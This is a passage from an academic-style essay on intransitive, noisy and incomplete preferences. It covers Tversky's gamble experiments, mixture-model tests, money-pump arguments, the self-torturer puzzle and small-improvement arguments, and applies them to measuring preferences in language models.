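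Other kinds of noise can violate even the weak form. Suppose that on each occasion x is worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, y is worth 1, 6 or 8, and z is worth 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but x beats y in five of the nine possible combinations, y beats z in five of nine, and z beats x in five of nine. The three values form an ordinary ranking on every occasion, and the cycle appears only when an experimenter counts the choices across occasions.

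A fixed threshold can also break weak stochastic transitivity. If x, y and z again have values 1.2, 0.6 and 0, the threshold is 1, and the agent guesses fairly whenever it has no preference, then z wins half of its trials against y, and y wins half of its trials against x. The weak form therefore requires z to win at least half of its trials against x, but z never wins. The weak form takes an exactly even split to mean that two options are equal in value, which is the assumption that Luce's theory rejects.

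People's choices in experiments often violate the strong form but rarely the weak and moderate forms, according to a 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that He and Natenzon quote. One of their examples comes from an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), in which inmates of a Michigan prison had to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates chose the largest rectangle 85% of the time over a slightly smaller one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over one with the same smaller area and a very different shape. They split evenly between the two smaller rectangles.

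He and Natenzon explain such results with a formula in which the probability of choosing the better option depends on the gap in value divided by a measure of how different the two options are. They prove that choice probabilities take this form exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. On this account, the smallest gap in value an agent can detect depends on which options it is comparing. An AI model might reliably choose $3,001 over $3,000 and still fail to detect a gap of several hundred dollars between a car and a sum of money.

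Chawla and colleagues found violations of the strong form in language models and took them to rule out a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise. A single ranking could still produce these violations if the noise varies between options.

### Cycles from ignoring small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a simple rule that produces strict cycles. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the brighter one. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally bright and chooses the more experienced one. Suppose there are three applicants:

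| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 6 |
| y | 123 | 4 |
| z | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers x to y and y to z on experience, because the IQ scores in each pair are only 3 points apart. But z's IQ score is 6 points higher than x's, so the employer prefers z to x. Tversky called this a *lexicographic semiorder*, in which attributes are compared in order of importance, with a threshold on the first. It is consistent with the proof that a semiorder's strict preferences are transitive, because in a semiorder, options that differ by less than the threshold stay tied instead of being ranked on a second attribute.

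Preferences can be intransitive even without a sharp threshold for noticing differences. Suppose an agent compares options one attribute at a time, squares each difference on the first attribute, multiplies each difference on the second by 1.5, and weighs the results against each other. Squaring shrinks small differences relative to large ones. Let x score 0 and 2 on the two attributes, y score 1 and 1, and z score 2 and 0. The second attribute outweighs the first by 1.5 to 1 when the agent compares x with y or y with z, so it prefers x to y and y to z. But the first attribute outweighs the second by 4 to 3 when it compares x with z, so it prefers z to x. Tversky proved that when agents compare options in this way on three or more attributes, their preferences are transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. With two attributes, their preferences are transitive only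 if they apply the same function to both, apart from a change of units.

He tested the threshold rule with five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were harder to judge than small differences in money. Tversky expected that, when comparing neighbouring gambles, some people would ignore the probabilities and take the larger prize, but that they would choose e over a because the difference in probability was too large to ignore.

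Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with no option to call the two equally good. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test, and all the violations were in the direction he had predicted. One participant said afterwards that he had chosen by the prize when the gambles were close and by the probability when they were far apart, and that he did not think this could make his choices intransitive.

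The spacing of the gambles also mattered in the way a threshold would suggest. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern Tversky had screened for when choosing among these gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

In a second experiment, the options were college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, keeping 15 of 36, and spaced the scores to suit each one's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples in their choices were intransitive, compared with 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30% under the lexicographic semiorder.

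### What counts as an intransitive preference?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that violations of weak stochastic transitivity do not establish intransitive preferences. They imagine an advisor who always meets her student at the place closest to where she is teaching. She ranks the three places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over time, she chooses A over B in two-thirds of cases, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle comes from counting majorities across days. Condorcet found the same paradox in voting, where the rankings belong to different voters instead of one person on different days.

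They propose a *mixture model* instead. On each trial the agent chooses according to some strict ranking, but the ranking may change between trials. Whenever a ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. The first two must occur together in at least P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1 of trials, so x has to beat z at least that often. Rearranging gives the *triangle inequality*:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

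For up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of strict rankings exactly when they satisfy every inequality of this kind. For six or more, they must also satisfy other conditions.

The triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity can disagree in both directions:

| Pattern | x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak form | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise of unequal size | 100% | 50.4% | 54.4% | Holds | Holds |
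| Fixed threshold with fair guessing | 50% | 50% | 100% | Fails | Holds |
| The advisor's three rankings | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Holds |
| A hypothetical second advisor | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails |
| Tversky's first participant, gambles a, c and e | 70% | 60% | 15% | Fails | Fails |

The second advisor looks more consistent than the first, but no mixture of rankings could produce those choices. Anyone who ranks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must rank A over C at least 80% of the time.

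Regenwetter and colleagues also object to Tversky's statistics. His significance test used a standard distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best fit lies on their boundary. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities on the same data, six of the eight participants violated at least one, but only the third participant's violations were significant (p = 0.01). The sixth participant's were borderline (p of about 0.05). The first participant violated six inequalities, but by amounts that could be due to chance (p = 0.34).

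They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with larger prizes and two new sets of gambles. One student violated the triangle inequalities significantly in two of the three sets, and nobody else did in any. At a 5% error rate, 54 tests would produce between two and three significant results by chance, and they found two. Their reanalysis of data from other studies gave less uniform results. Four of twelve gray jays showed significant violations, but none of five people who had each made a very large number of choices did.

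Tversky's test assumes that a person has one stable preference for each pair, that the majority of their choices reveals it, and that the rest are errors. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) traces the controversy over his conclusion to the fact that his analysis also did not allow each participant a different true preference order. The mixture test assumes that the agent ranks the options without ties on every trial. It also assumes that trials are independent, that the mix of rankings stays the same throughout, and that the agent never makes mistakes.

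So neither result shows what happened on any single trial. Someone who really prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but makes a mistake on a third of their choices, will produce the same two-thirds majorities as the advisor and pass the triangle test. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data. They estimate that their test would detect about 77% of violations chosen at random, but that average does not show how well the test detects the particular cycles Tversky predicted.

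Their reanalysis weakens the case for cycles in ordinary choices between gambles. Tversky himself said that he aimed to produce intransitivity under special conditions, not to find out whether people's preferences are transitive in general. Birnbaum (2010) also casts doubt on Tversky's explanation, which was that people follow a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum devised three new tests of this rule and found that few people's choices fitted any version of it.

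Close options make false cycles especially likely. If an agent chooses at random within each of three pairs, and the experimenter runs an odd number of trials per pair, the majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues think some of Tversky's gambles were close enough for this to matter, and recommend letting participants say they are indifferent. With language models, researchers can reduce the sampling problem by reading choice probabilities directly from the model. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, where they applied both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings to five models. Researchers still have to decide which of the two a transitive agent should satisfy.

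## Can steps too small to notice add up to a loss?

Suppose an agent notices only differences in value larger than 1, and it owns an item it values at 10. A trader offers to swap this for an item the agent values at 9.6. The agent has no preference between the two and agrees. It agrees again when the trader offers items worth 9.2 and then 8.8, because each swap lowers the value by only 0.4. But 10 and 8.8 are 1.2 apart, so the agent now strictly prefers the item it started with to the one it has.

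The agent might even pay to get its original item back. If payments are on the same scale as the items' values, it strictly prefers the original item minus a payment to the 8.8 item as long as the payment is under 0.2. If the trader charges 0.1 and repeats the cycle, each charge is too small for the agent to notice, but after eleven rounds it has paid 1.1, which is enough to notice. The trader could also keep offering slightly worse items. Twenty-five swaps that each lose 0.4 would take the agent from 10 to 0 without a noticeable drop at any step.

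### The money-pump argument

A *money pump* is a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the first example, from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts to offer a professor. The professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays the dean $20 for each trade to a preferred contract. After three trades, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

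Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that this version covers only cycles of strict preference, and the slide from 10 to 8.8 contains no such cycle. Lehrer and Wagner (1985) had already taken up the problem for semiorders in *Intransitive indifference*. The standard version is also weak because an agent that foresees the exploitation can refuse to trade at all, which Dougherty calls the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*.

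Gustafsson tries to deal with both problems. His example is someone who likes sugar in coffee, cares only about taste, and cannot taste the difference between one lump and two or between two and three. This drinker prefers three lumps to one, and the other two pairs are tied. The argument that such preferences are irrational needs these premises:

- **Ties are indifference.** The drinker values tied cups equally and has no preferential gap between them.
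- **Preferences have a margin.** If the drinker prefers one cup to another, some charge would make the better cup less attractive than before but still leave it preferred.
- **Charges break ties.** If two cups are tied and a charge makes one of them less attractive than before, the drinker prefers the other.
- **Foresight.** The drinker knows every offer in advance and takes their own later choices into account.
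- **Only the remaining options matter.** What the drinker could have had earlier has no bearing on a choice now.
- **Exploitation is a sign of irrationality.** If an otherwise rational agent pays for something it knew it could keep for free, its preferences are at fault.

The argument first turns the ties into a cycle by adding a small charge to two of the cups. The charge on the three-lump cup is small enough that the drinker still prefers that cup to the one-lump cup. The drinker now prefers the two-lump cup to the charged three-lump cup, because they were tied before the charge. The charge on the two-lump cup is even smaller, so the drinker still prefers that cup to the charged three-lump cup. The drinker now prefers the one-lump cup to the charged two-lump cup, because they too were tied before the charge. The drinker therefore prefers the charged three-lump cup to the one-lump cup, the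 one-lump cup to the charged two-lump cup, and the charged two-lump cup to the charged three-lump cup.

The exploiter then gives the drinker the charged three-lump cup and announces three offers, any of which ends the trading if accepted. The first is to pay a little more and keep the cup, the second is to swap it for the one-lump cup, and the third is to swap it for the charged two-lump cup. The drinker reasons backwards from the third offer, which they would accept. At the second offer, they would therefore be choosing between one lump and the charged two lumps, and they would take one lump. So the first offer is a choice between paying a little more for three lumps and ending up with one lump. They pay, although they could have kept the cup by refusing all three offers.

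Foresight doesn't help here, but the two premises about charges don't hold for an agent with a fixed threshold on overall value. If the three cups are worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0 and the threshold is 1, a charge must exceed 1 to make the best cup noticeably worse, but must be below 0.2 to leave that cup preferred to the worst one. Gustafsson anticipates this problem and suggests replacing the charge with a small chance of a larger one. That can keep the best cup preferred to the worst, but it doesn't make charges break ties. Even if a charge of 1.1 reduced the best cup's value to 0.1, the drinker would still have no preference between it and the middle cup at 0.6.

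Gustafsson replies that anyone whose options stay tied despite a noticeable charge can be exploited by a different money pump, which he designed for preferential gaps. But that pump requires an option that is tied with each of A, B and C when A is preferred to B and B to C, which a semiorder does not allow.

He also has a way to produce a cycle without using charges to break ties. It uses three gambles, each of which gives the drinker a cup that depends on which of three events occurs:

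| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Second | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Third | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

The first gamble is better than the second in event 1 and tied with it in the other two. In the same way, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. So a drinker who prefers any gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the others will have cyclic preferences. But if the ties arise because the drinker can't tell the cups apart, a tied cup may be slightly worse, and the rule doesn't account for that. When the three events are equally likely, all three gambles offer the same cups with the same chances, so the drinker has no reason to prefer any of them.

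The argument works much better if the threshold applies to taste alone and the drinker notices every cent. A charge then breaks a tie, because the drinker takes the cheaper of two cups that taste the same. But Tversky's employer followed the same rule with IQ and experience, and it produces cycles of strict preference. An agent that ignores small differences in one attribute while noticing them in another is therefore the natural target of a money pump.

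### Ways to avoid the loss

An agent could refuse every swap that it does not strictly prefer. It would then stay at 10, because the original slide assumes that the agent will trade when it has no preference. But it would also refuse small improvements. It would turn down 10.4, and so never go on to 10.8 and 11.2, although it strictly prefers 11.2 to 10. The policy also fails if the trader adds a noticeable bonus to each swap, because the agent then prefers to trade.

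Memory offers some protection. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that Gustafsson's standard example treats the agent as if it had no memory and each choice were its last. An agent that never accepts anything noticeably worse than an option it has given up would refuse the third swap and stop at 9.2, and its loss could never exceed the threshold.

Under this policy, an agent's choice depends partly on options it no longer has. Gustafsson objects that losing an option is a sunk cost, which gives the agent no reason to favour one remaining option over another. The objection is weaker when a tie comes from poor discrimination, because comparing the remaining options with the lost one gives evidence about their value. The 8.8 item is noticeably worse than the 10 item and the 9.2 item is not, so the 9.2 item must be worth more than the 8.8 item. An agent can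 use that information without caring about the past for its own sake.

Comparing every offer with the starting point works in the same way, but it detects no loss before the third swap, since 9.6 and 9.2 are both tied with 10. To detect the loss in the first swap, the agent needs a different reference point, such as an item worth 8.8, which is noticeably worse than 10 but not noticeably worse than 9.6. Gustafsson himself accepts such indirect comparisons as a way to tell two cups apart (the trace in the previous section is built from them). An agent that relies on them denies that its ties are indifference. The agent also has to make extra comparisons, and a suitable reference point may not be available.

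Finally, the agent could plan to keep the original item and stick to the plan. In the slide, it can do this without going against its preferences, because each swap is a tie. Gustafsson objects that if the agent doesn't prefer following the plan, it wouldn't be irrational to abandon it. This gives a reason to doubt that rationality requires sticking to the plan, but an agent that does so still avoids the loss.

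Avoiding the loss by planning is harder when the agent strictly prefers every step, because it must then either act against its preferences, which Gustafsson considers irrational, or change them, which he says concedes the argument. He responds similarly to the finding that real people do not let traders keep taking their money this way. He says people who escape by revising their preferences have learned the argument's lesson.

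### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the best-known example of this harder case. A woman wears a device that passes an electric current through her body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She has tried the settings beforehand and cannot feel any difference between neighbouring ones, though she can between settings that are far apart. At 1,000 she would have $10 million and be in so much pain that she would give all the money back to return to 0.

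At every setting she prefers to go one higher, since she will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. Yet she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so her preferences form a cycle. Quinn thought that such preferences were natural and that the standard theory of rational choice needed revision. He thought she should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and treat that decision as binding. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) also argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

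In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) reject the claim that neighbouring settings are the same to her. Suppose that during the trial period she visits the settings repeatedly, in different orders, and gives each a description such as "not painful" or "slightly painful". She will describe 0 and 1,000 differently, so the frequency with which she uses each description must differ between some neighbouring settings. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. She should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. At some point, the extra money will no longer make up for the extra pain.

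She would need about 65,000 descriptions of each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small directly at the 5% significance level. But she can compare settings 100 steps apart and divide the difference by 100 to find how much worse each step makes things on average, even if she never feels a single step.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, connect the puzzle to the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so after enough removals a single grain should still be a heap. Similarly, if setting 0 is painless and each setting feels the same as the one before, in that it produces the same mix of pain levels, setting 1,000 should be painless too. Since it is agonising, at least one pair of neighbouring settings must feel different. Luce's theory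 is consistent with this, because it implies only that she cannot tell neighbours apart when she compares them directly. That does not support the conclusion that she feels no worse after each turn.

Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain how a direct comparison can hide a difference. Suppose that when setting 750 comes right after setting 0, she reports "great pain" 51% of the time and "very great pain" the rest of the time. When setting 751 comes right after setting 0, she reports "great pain" only 49% of the time. But when she switches between 750 and 751, she reports "great pain" half the time at both settings. Repeating this comparison would never show the difference, because what she feels depends partly on the previous setting.

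The puzzle also remains if each step is noticeable but slight, since $10,000 may seem worth a little more pain every time. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that she is ignoring pain, in which neighbouring settings are similar, and deciding by money, in which they differ more. They propose that she put a price on moving to each setting from a distant baseline. If she would need $60,000 to give up a move from 0 to setting 11, but would pay $50,000 to avoid a move from 0 to setting 749, then 11 is better than 749. The resulting ranking is transitive because every setting gets a number. But if her prices are uncertain by more than the value of a single step, she will be able to find a good range of settings but not the single best one.

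Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that if there is a step she should refuse, answers of this kind would require her to refuse it even when it is the only one on offer. They imagine Barry, who already has back pain and can earn $100,000 by taking one injection that makes it imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, even if his pain is at the level where the self-torturer ought to stop. They also question whether the frequencies of her descriptions matter to someone who cares only about how she feels now. In their view, avoiding serious pain is a vague project, with no exact point at which it fails, so she may stop at a setting even though the next step, considered alone, would be better.

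Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's problem is just a sorites, because at each step she also has to decide whether the extra pain is worth the money. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this comparison can itself form a sorites. In his illustrative model, each turn adds 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of pain grows by about a third. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of disutility and the eleventh about 5.8, so she should stop at 10. From setting 16 onward, she is worse off than if she had never started. When her preferences are vague, there is a range of best settings instead of a single one, and Elson thinks she should stop somewhere within it.

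On this view, Barry should refuse the injection if his pain is clearly past that range. That is hard to accept if the injection makes him feel no worse. Elson concedes that truly imperceptible steps remain a problem for every account.

### When a real agent would lose

For the loss to be real, the agent must care about something that its individual comparisons fail to register. The swaps must also tend to go in one direction. A trader who offered improvements as often as downgrades would not reliably make the agent worse off, and to offer only downgrades, the trader has to see differences that the agent cannot. Gustafsson says that being exploited by someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. The slide from 10 to 8.8 can therefore cost an agent a great deal without showing that its preferences are irrational. (Gradual wear could have the same effect without any trader.)

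The agent must also be unable to keep track of where it started. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each earlier stage, attributes the pain to an accidental injury and expects no further offers. He seems rational at every step but still ends up in agony.

Charging the agent to return is harder than lowering the value of what it holds. In the opening example, the agent strictly prefers paying to not paying only if the price is below 0.2. Another forum post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, notes that a small enough payment may not exist. If the smallest possible payment were 0.25, the agent might still pay, but its preferences would not require it to.

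Noise slows the trader but does not stop the loss. If the agent's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with one noise unit equal to one unit of value, it accepts a swap that loses 0.4 units of value about 40% of the time. A trader who can repeat refused offers without penalty would need seven or eight offers, on average, to move the agent from an item worth 10 to one worth 8.8. The agent could protect itself by comparing each pair 25 times and swapping only if the new item won a majority, which would cut its acceptance rate to about one in six if the errors were independent. Repeating comparisons would not help an agent with a sharp threshold, because every comparison would give the same tie.

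## How can a failure to discriminate be told from indifference or a missing preference?

Whether small steps can add up to a loss depends partly on why an agent treats neighbouring options as tied. One test is to improve one of them slightly. If the agent values them equally, even a tiny improvement should make it choose the improved option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this idea in 1954, and Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

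### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same idea to argue that two options can be neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), imagines a diner who is choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie and cares only about which tastes better right now. The diner tries both and judges that neither tastes better. A dollop of whipped cream then makes the pie tastier than it was, but the diner still judges that neither the improved pie nor the sorbet tastes better than the other. In general form, the argument runs:

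1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, B could take A's place in the second premise, and A+ would be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

All the comparisons must be about the same quality, here taste. Chang criticises versions of the test that improve an option by adding something that may be irrelevant to the comparison, such as a dollar. If a researcher asks a model which of two essays is clearer, offering a dollar with one essay does not make that essay clearer.

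To apply the argument to preferences, an experimenter must find a tie between A and B, a preference for A+ over A, and a tie between A+ and B. An agent that values A and B equally cannot produce all three results. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown therefore relies on preferential gaps, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown would favour either one if it became slightly more attractive.

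But an agent that fails to notice small differences can produce all three results. In the simplest case, the agent misses an improvement. An experimenter may add a little cream and assume that the pie is now better, but if the diner cannot taste the cream, the tie will persist for that reason alone. Chang advises enlarging any improvement that falls within the diner's margin of error, for instance with a second dollop and some cinnamon.

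This is good advice, but the small-improvement test cannot separate a preferential gap from a failure to discriminate, although it does rule out exact indifference. Suppose the plain pie scores 5 for taste, the sorbet 5.6 and the pie with cream 6.2, and the diner notices only differences larger than 1. The diner prefers the pie with cream to the plain pie, because they are 1.2 apart, and ties the sorbet with both, because it is only 0.6 from each. A preferential gap would give the same three results, even though here the sorbet tastes better than the plain pie and worse than the pie with cream.

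### Does the chooser merely not know?

Donald Regan thinks that either one of any two items is better or they are equally good, and that people who accept the argument's first premise, that neither item is better, have mistaken ignorance for knowledge. Chang recounts his objection in the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays. The premises seem plausible together only when the items are very different, such as a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer. But such comparisons are hard to get right, so a careful judge should say that they do not know which career is better, rather than that neither is.

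Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee comparing a metaphysician with a moral philosopher. Its members read all of both candidates' work, discuss it at length and collect opinions from across the country. If they still conclude that neither is the more talented philosopher, their care is positive evidence for that conclusion. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a difference such care could reveal. In Duffy and Smith's experiment, participants could look at the two lines as often as they liked, but their forced choices were still no better than chance when the lines differed by a pixel.

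In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that some comparisons are up to the person making them. The diner is the authority on which dessert tastes better to them, so there seems to be no hidden fact they could be ignorant of. But Chang allows for a margin of error even here, and Regan's side needs that margin to argue that the diner might still not know which tastes better. It is less clear that an AI agent has this authority, because language models may not report their internal states accurately.

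The same disagreement arises over preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg does not create one. In an online debate, one participant objected that the dollar fails to break the tie only because it is so hard to predict how much the agent would value the egg or the album. If the agent had perfect information and was still tied, the participant argued, it would take the extra dollar. Someone replied that this is a strong claim, because such gaps in preference seem possible even with perfect information. A person who knows exactly how three ice creams taste might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and yet prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

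The ice-cream eater may know everything about the flavours and still have only a rough impression of how much they like each one, so the answer depends on what perfect information would include. They could be ignorant of which flavour they like more, but if there is no fact about that, no further information would break the tie. The defender of gaps is also right that gaps are hard to deny if preferences are just patterns of choice, but Luce's coffee drinker has gaps on this definition too.

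### Parity and vagueness

Chang accepts the premises of the small-improvement argument but denies that they show that the options are incomparable. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that, besides being better, worse or equally good, one thing can be *on a par* with another. Her 1997 essay compares this to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, a distance that has a size but no direction. Similarly, the difference in talent between Eunice and Janice could be large without favouring either.

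Chang's main argument that such options are comparable uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference of one kind cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so she works back up the series and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Critics can object that many small differences may together make a pair incomparable even if no single one does, as in the sorites paradox.

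If two options are on a par, a more sensitive agent would not find the better one, because neither is better. Chang also argues, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that giving each item a range of values cannot represent parity. Horan's model gives each option a range, so by Chang's argument, choices that fit the model well would not be evidence of parity. Parity also doesn't guarantee that an agent lacks a preference. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one, and an agent may have one of those permissible preferences.

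Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, offers a different explanation. He imagines ranking churches from most to least impressive and comparing each with Stonehenge. St Peter's, at the top, is more impressive than Stonehenge, and a village chapel near the bottom is less impressive. For some churches in between, there is no determinate answer. It may be that neither the church nor Stonehenge is more impressive, or it may be vague which one is, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

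Broome argues that these two accounts cannot be combined. Suppose there is a zone of churches that are neither more nor less impressive than Stonehenge, and that its upper edge is blurred. For a church at the edge, it would be false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but not false that the church is. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make the church more impressive, just as it would be enough to decide who should get a prize. He calls this the *collapsing principle*. It places the church above the zone, which makes the edge sharp. Since comparisons of this kind seem to have blurred edges, he favours vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many proposed counterexamples to the principle, which weaken his argument.

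The small-improvement argument does not show which of these views is right. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that it fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and Chang agrees that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She argues against vagueness from how people may respond. People can reasonably settle a vague case by stipulation, for instance by deciding that the man counts as bald, but she thinks that stipulating which career is better would leave the real question open. Her argument is about what hard choices are like for the people who face them, and it gives an experimenter little to measure in an AI agent.

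### Comparing both options with a third

Economists have tried to tell indifference from a missing preference by looking at choices. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) challenges the common belief that preferences revealed by choices must be complete by relaxing a standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. An option is *choosable* from a menu if the agent sometimes picks it from that menu. The standard axiom says that if x is choosable from some menu containing y, then x is choosable from every menu that contains x and from which y is choosable. The relaxed axiom requires x to be choosable from a menu containing it only if, for every option choosable from that menu, x is choosable from some menu containing that option.

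Suppose the diner finds both the sorbet and the plain pie choosable when offered only those two. When pie with cream is added to the menu, only the sorbet and the pie with cream are choosable. This violates the standard axiom because the sorbet is still choosable but the plain pie, which was choosable alongside it, no longer is. It satisfies the relaxed axiom because the plain pie was never choosable alongside the pie with cream. An experimenter can observe more directly which options are choosable by letting people pick several at once, as in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021).

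*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) extends this approach to choice probabilities. An agent counts as indifferent between x and y only if it treats them alike in every other comparison. For any third option z, it must prefer x to z exactly when it prefers y to z, and prefer z to x exactly when it prefers z to y. Broome is inclined to define "equally impressive" in the same way. If the agent has no preference between x and y but treats them differently in some other comparison, Ok and Tserenjigmid classify it as indecisive.

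One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples has the same pattern as the desserts. The agent splits its choices evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. When all three are available, it chooses x half the time and y half the time. No complete ranking with ties can produce this, because x would have to tie with both y and z, which would make y and z tied as well. They find it much more reasonable to conclude that the agent is indecisive about x.

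However, the diner who notices only differences larger than 1 would make the same choices. Let x be the sorbet, y the pie with cream and z the plain pie. Offered all three, the diner can taste that the pie with cream is better than the plain pie, and guesses between the sorbet and the pie with cream. So this test distinguishes exact indifference from everything else, but it does not distinguish a failure to discriminate from a missing preference. This fits Ok and Tserenjigmid's account, which counts a lack of information about the options or about one's own tastes among the causes of indecisiveness. They also show that some standard models of noisy choice can be interpreted as describing an agent with incomplete preferences.

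The test also depends on choice probabilities of exactly 0% and 100%. An agent that has some chance of choosing each option passes the test for indifference between all of them, even if it chooses x over y 99% of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that a person who did this more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes mistakes, and they treat their test only as a necessary condition. For a language model sampled at a positive temperature, researchers would have to set a cut-off, such as 75%, for what counts as a preference.

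### A pattern that one threshold forbids

A fixed threshold does rule out one pattern of ties, which appeared in the earlier example of a car tied with both $4,000 and $2,000. If an agent prefers x to y and y to z, then x and z are more than two thresholds apart, so no fourth option can be tied with both.

A tie can therefore survive one noticeable improvement, but not two in a row. The diner's tie between the sorbet and the pie survived the cream, but a second noticeable improvement would raise the pie above 7.2, over 1.6 better than the sorbet, and the diner would notice that difference.

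To find the pattern, an experimenter needs to compare w only with x and z, the best and worst of the three options. If w ties with both and strict preferences are transitive, w also ties with the middle option, y. An agent that preferred y to w would also prefer x to w, and one that preferred w to y would also prefer w to z, so either preference would contradict one of the observed ties.

Broome's churches could show this pattern. If three of the churches tied with Stonehenge are each noticeably more impressive than the next, neither a single threshold nor one that grows with the value of the options can explain all three ties. Gustafsson's money pump for preferential gaps depends on the same pattern.

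If the options are comparable at all, the improvements must eventually break the tie, as happened when GPT-4o was choosing between money and a car and the money rose from $3,000 to $10,000. Andreou has considered cases in which even huge improvements leave the tie in place. She thinks this argument for incomparability can also be avoided, but in a way that points to something unusual within at least one of the options, which is hard to class as good, bad or fairly neutral.

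### Three simulated agents

In this simulation, three agents each have to choose between A and B. A+0.1 is a version of A that is better by 0.1 units, and A−2 is a version that is worse by 2 units.

- The *exact* agent values A and B equally. It always chooses the better option and flips a fair coin if two options are equal.
- The *noisy* agent follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with one noise unit equal to one unit of value. B is worth 0.16 more than A.
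- The *gapped* agent has two rankings, and prefers an option only if it is higher in both. B is worth 3 more than A in one ranking and 3 less in the other. The agent flips a fair coin when the rankings disagree.

The gapped agent follows the idea behind Flanigan and Si's model, in which one person has several priorities. Each priority ranks the options completely, and conflict arises when strong priorities favor opposing options. The table shows how often each agent chooses the first option in a pair, assuming presentation order has no effect.

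| Comparison | Exact | Noisy | Gapped |
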